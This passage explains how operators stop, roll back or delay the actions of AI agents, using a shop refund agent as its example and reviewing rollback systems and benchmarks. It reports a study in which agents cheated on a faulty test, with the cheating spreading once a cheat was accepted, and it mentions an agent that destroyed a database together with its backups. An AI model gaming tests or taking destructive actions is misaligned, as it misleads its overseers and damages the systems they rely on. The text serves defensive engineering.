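Suppose the manager notices the overpayments and ends the agent's process just after ticket 212. The model will choose no more actions, but several refunds may still be waiting in the payment company's queue. A helper agent may still be writing to customers. The access token still works for any program that has a copy. The agent may also have paid a customer without marking her order as refunded, so the clerk who takes over may pay her again.

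Withdrawing the token solves only part of the problem. Zhou and Zhang point out that once an agent has submitted a request, only the service executing it can prevent its effect. Revoking access to a data source blocks further reading, but a helper that has already copied the customer list still has it.

An orderly stop might therefore go like this:

1. The shop revokes the agent's access, so that it can't start anything new in the meantime. It withdraws the underlying permission as well as the token, because otherwise the harness may simply obtain another token.

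2. It halts every agent that the refund agent started, which requires a record of who delegated work to whom. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that follows such a record but leaves a shared agent its access as long as another valid authorisation supports it. A helper that also answers questions for the sales team could go on doing that.

3. It settles the pending operations. It cancels what the payment company can still cancel, lets the rest finish, and asks about any refund whose outcome is unknown. Until it gets an answer, it counts that refund as paid, so that nobody spends the same money twice.

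4. It records which tickets are finished, which are half-finished and which nobody has touched, and saves the agent's context for whoever investigates.

If the shop halted the helpers before it revoked access, the agent could start new ones. But revoking access in the middle of a job can also do harm. An agent moving the order database to a new provider may leave half the orders in each place. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google's reliability engineers use agents on live systems and requires every agent action to be highly interruptible. For the database, this could mean moving the orders in small batches and keeping the old copy in use until the last batch has arrived. An agent with a proper way to end its task can also help tidy up, but the shop shouldn't depend on the cooperation of the agent it is trying to stop.

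### Unknown outcomes

Pending operations are hardest to settle when a service has acted but its confirmation never arrived, as on ticket 212. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 simulated workflows, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. It ran each workflow once normally and once with a lost confirmation, and measured recovery only where the agent had succeeded in the normal run.

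Two small open models completed 83.5% of the normal runs but recovered from only 46.7% of the faults. In 53.3% of runs with plain retries, the operation took effect twice. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, were no safer, recovering 21.5% of the time with plain retries.

The most effective remedy was to have the services, rather than the agents, recognise and ignore repeated requests. When all 12 workflows used such services, the commercial models recovered 97.2% of the time and caused no duplicates. Attaching a key to each request produced only 33.2% recovery when many of the services ignored the key. In four of the workflows, checking whether the first attempt had worked before retrying raised recovery from 43.1% to 75.0%.

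A fault in the middle of a change was much harder to repair. In the same four workflows, retrying never worked, and checking first worked in only one.

Twelve simulated workflows are a small sample, and the results depend heavily on the retry rule that the researchers imposed, so they don't show how a model would act without that rule. They still give the shop a good reason to ask, before signing a contract, whether the payment company detects duplicate refunds.

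### Ways to undo an action

*Revisable by Design* (*Revisable by Design*, 2026) distinguishes between the agent's context, which the harness can always roll back by cutting the text short, and the state of the world, which it can roll back only in part. In the strict sense, an action is reversible if another action leaves everything as it was before:

undo(action(world)) = world

Preventing a harmful change is usually easier than undoing it. In a trial run, the tool reports what a call would change without making the change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require every system that agents use to offer trial runs. With staged changes, the agent works on a copy, and the real system changes only when a person or program accepts the result.

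A database transaction is a group of changes that the database makes together or not at all. If the agent fails halfway, the database discards any changes already made. But a transaction in the shop's database can't cancel a courier booking, and one that stays open for hours can delay others who need the same records.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative for long jobs in *Sagas* (1987). They divided the job into short transactions, *T*, and gave each one a compensating action, *C*, that undoes its effects. If the third transaction fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the first two in reverse order:

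T₁, T₂, T₃ fails → C₂, C₁

For example, an agent replacing a broken mug might reserve a new one from stock, book a courier and then fail to produce a shipping label. The compensating actions would cancel the courier and return the mug to stock. This may not restore the original situation, since the courier may charge a cancellation fee and another customer may have found the mug sold out. Undoing changes gets harder when several agents work at once, because other agents may already have acted on the changes that one agent needs to undo. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the part of its design that current production systems are furthest from supporting.

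Deletion is easier to make reversible. A system can hide a record immediately but wait, say, 30 days to erase it, as long as the agent can't shorten the delay. Backups protect against other kinds of damage, but only if the agent can't reach them. The PocketOS backups were within the agent's reach and disappeared with the database. The shop should practise restoring its backups and keep them in an account whose credentials never appear on the agent's machine. Even then, if the agent deletes the orders at 5 p.m., a backup from the previous midnight won't contain that day's orders.

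### Research systems that give agents an undo

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) based an early system for running agents on the ability to undo actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so the agent could act first if the user could reverse the result. For example, the system could copy an e-mail before deleting it. For actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an e-mail, they proposed limiting the possible damage in advance, perhaps by letting the agent read mail but not send it.

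Later systems restrict more carefully when an effect may leave the agent's control. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether the system can reverse them and whether it can delay them. It carries out reversible actions, such as a hotel booking, immediately and compensates for them if the job fails. It delays irreversible ones, such as the confirmation e-mail, until the whole group of actions is ready to become final. In one test it released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones.

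When the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail, agents using Atomix finished 57% of customer service tasks with no leftover effects, compared with 0 to 7% for most alternatives. Replaying from saved checkpoints reached 53%, which is effectively the same with 30 tasks. Atomix's advantage over checkpoints is that it can hold a message back. This protection depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

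*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also holds effects back, but checks the whole chain before releasing any of them. For example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and posts the summary in a company chat. Each step looks reasonable, and the summary may not even contain the key in its original form. Cordon records that the message came from the log, keeps it in an outbox, and compares the complete chain with the policy.

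In 45 risky workflows, an agent without protection carried out the harmful effect every time. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues had designed the workflows around this kind of problem, so a company shouldn't expect a perfect score on its own workflows. In rollback tests, Cordon restored local files in about four milliseconds, but it can't undo a message it has already released.

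In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) apply the saga pattern to agents that choose their steps as they go. Their software logs every tool call and pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If a job fails and neither retrying nor an alternative helps, ordinary code runs the reversing tools in the right order, so the model doesn't have to work out how to recover.

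In a test with three flight bookings, the last booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. The agent with RAC succeeded in two of three attempts, while the same agent without RAC failed all three. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, none of the systems succeeded in any attempt, so these results don't support strong conclusions. A more serious weakness is that RAC assumes a tool has no side effects if it can't find another tool to reverse them. It would assume this of the shop's e-mail tool, so the rollback would ignore every message the agent had sent.

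Being able to undo actions can also make agents more effective. STRATUS is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. *POLAR* (2026) explains that one of these agents keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses them if a severity measure shows that a repair hasn't helped. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two benchmarks. *POLAR* argues, however, that nobody can review such a rollback in advance, because the list of actions to reverse exists only once the agent has taken them.

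These systems are still exceptions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### What nobody can take back, and a 24-hour hold

The shop can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. A settled refund is somewhere in between, because the shop can ask for the money back but the customer may refuse. When the shop can't reliably undo an effect, it can gain time to intervene only by delaying that effect.

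Suppose the refund tool holds every payment for 24 hours. The agent handles 400 tickets a day at a steady pace, and on 40 of them it pays 23 dollars too much, a loss of 920 dollars a day. As soon as someone notices, the shop cancels everything it is still holding. The loss is then

loss = 920 dollars × (days until someone notices − 1), or zero if that is negative

| Time until someone notices | Loss without the hold | Loss with the hold |
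|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | $767 | $0 |
| 30 hours | $1,150 | $230 |
| 10 days | $9,200 | $8,280 |

The hold gives excellent protection if someone checks the refunds every day, but almost none otherwise. It also makes 360 customers a day wait for refunds the agent calculated correctly, which seems acceptable in a shop that promises refunds within five days.

The shop has to delay the e-mails too, or customers will hear about refunds that it later cancels. The agent must not be able to release a payment early. If the manager only ends the agent's process, the held refunds will still go out the next day.

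### Checks that fail together

A shop with a monitor, a manager and a 24-hour hold may feel safe because a mistake has to get past all of them. For two checks,

chance that both miss = chance the first misses × chance the second misses what the first missed

Suppose the monitor and the manager each miss 10% of wrong refunds. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of wrong refunds get past both. If the manager catches half of what the monitor misses, 5% get past both. If she misses exactly the same refunds as the monitor, 10% do, and her check adds nothing. So the shop can't work out the combined miss rate from the two separate rates, and has to measure how often the manager catches wrong refunds that the monitor misses. In Anthropic's August test of approvals, people did even worse on the dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed than they did overall.

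Using more agents as checks makes independence even less likely, because agents can influence each other as well as share weaknesses. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that just returned the test's expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

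Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. Once it contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated.

If four agents each cheat 7% of the time, independently of one another, all four cheat in about 0.0024% of cases. If the first cheats 7% of the time and each of the others then follows with a probability of 94%, all four cheat in about 5.8% of cases, roughly 2,400 times as often.

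Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid's main explanation is that agents take acceptance as permission, but a rejected cheat also shows them a method that passes the faulty test. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

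Warnings from honest agents helped, especially early. In one experiment without labels, a single warning reduced the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The spread isn't inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used only one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the cheat was usually one that Vaid had planted. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may differ a lot for refunds. The study is still strong evidence that an operator can't treat agents that read each other's work as independent checks.

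It also affects how the shop should restart after a failure. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The manager should therefore keep the full record of a bad run for investigators, but start the next run without it. *AgentRewind* (2026) instead restores the agent's context and its surroundings to the same checkpoint, but carries over information from earlier attempts. That can stop an agent from repeating a mistake, though Vaid's results suggest that it might also pass on a bad method.

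Checks that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. A spending cap in code doesn't depend on a model's judgment, and a backup still helps if the manager was asleep. But a wrong price in the order database can mislead the agent, the monitor and the manager at once.

### When the safety system causes the failure

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, proposed in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017) that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents involve either an attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behavior by a part meant mainly to improve reliability. His examples were three failures at Amazon's cloud business. In one, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service by following a procedure that was presumably there to tolerate faults. *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems*, an InfoQ interview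 with him, explains that extra reliability often brings extra complexity, which can lead to new failures.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), he applies this to agents that repair live systems. He expects them to fix many faults, but one day to meet a fault they can't handle and make it worse by trying to repair it before any person gets involved. The engineers will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did to it, perhaps while the agents continue to interfere.

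He was responding to Tane (2026), who argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should respond first when something breaks. Tane says companies limit their alerts because people's attention is scarce, while agents could run thousands of cheap checks and find small problems early. An agent that found a cause would usually propose a code change for an engineer to accept or reject. If it couldn't solve the problem, it would call a person and hand over its evidence. Tane is building a company on this idea, so he has a commercial interest in it.

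Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google are more cautious. They accept that an agent's failures can spread further and faster than a person's, so they limit what any agent can break. They require rate limits, automatic cut-offs for runaway agents, and tools that can't take down production on their own, whether a person or an agent is using them. An agent that needs to move traffic away from a group of servers must send a request to a separate system, which first checks that the other servers have room.

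Evidence from real use supports both sides. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* reports that one company's agents cut diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months, while another company's system had 7.1% agent-induced errors after more than a year. Every such figure comes from the company that built the agent. Hochstein's conjecture also concerns what causes the remaining major incidents, not how many there are, so automation could prevent 90 failures, cause 5 new ones, and still be responsible for most of the serious incidents.

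His warning applies to undo systems too. Perera and colleagues tested SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a model plans both the job and its compensating actions. They had to repair the code of the copy they tested. On one task that couldn't be completed, with its limits removed, the system kept replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. The shop's monitor could misread the returns policy and cancel hundreds of correct refunds. The shop should limit its repair tools as strictly as it limits the agent, for example by requiring a person to confirm any rollback of more than 20 refunds.
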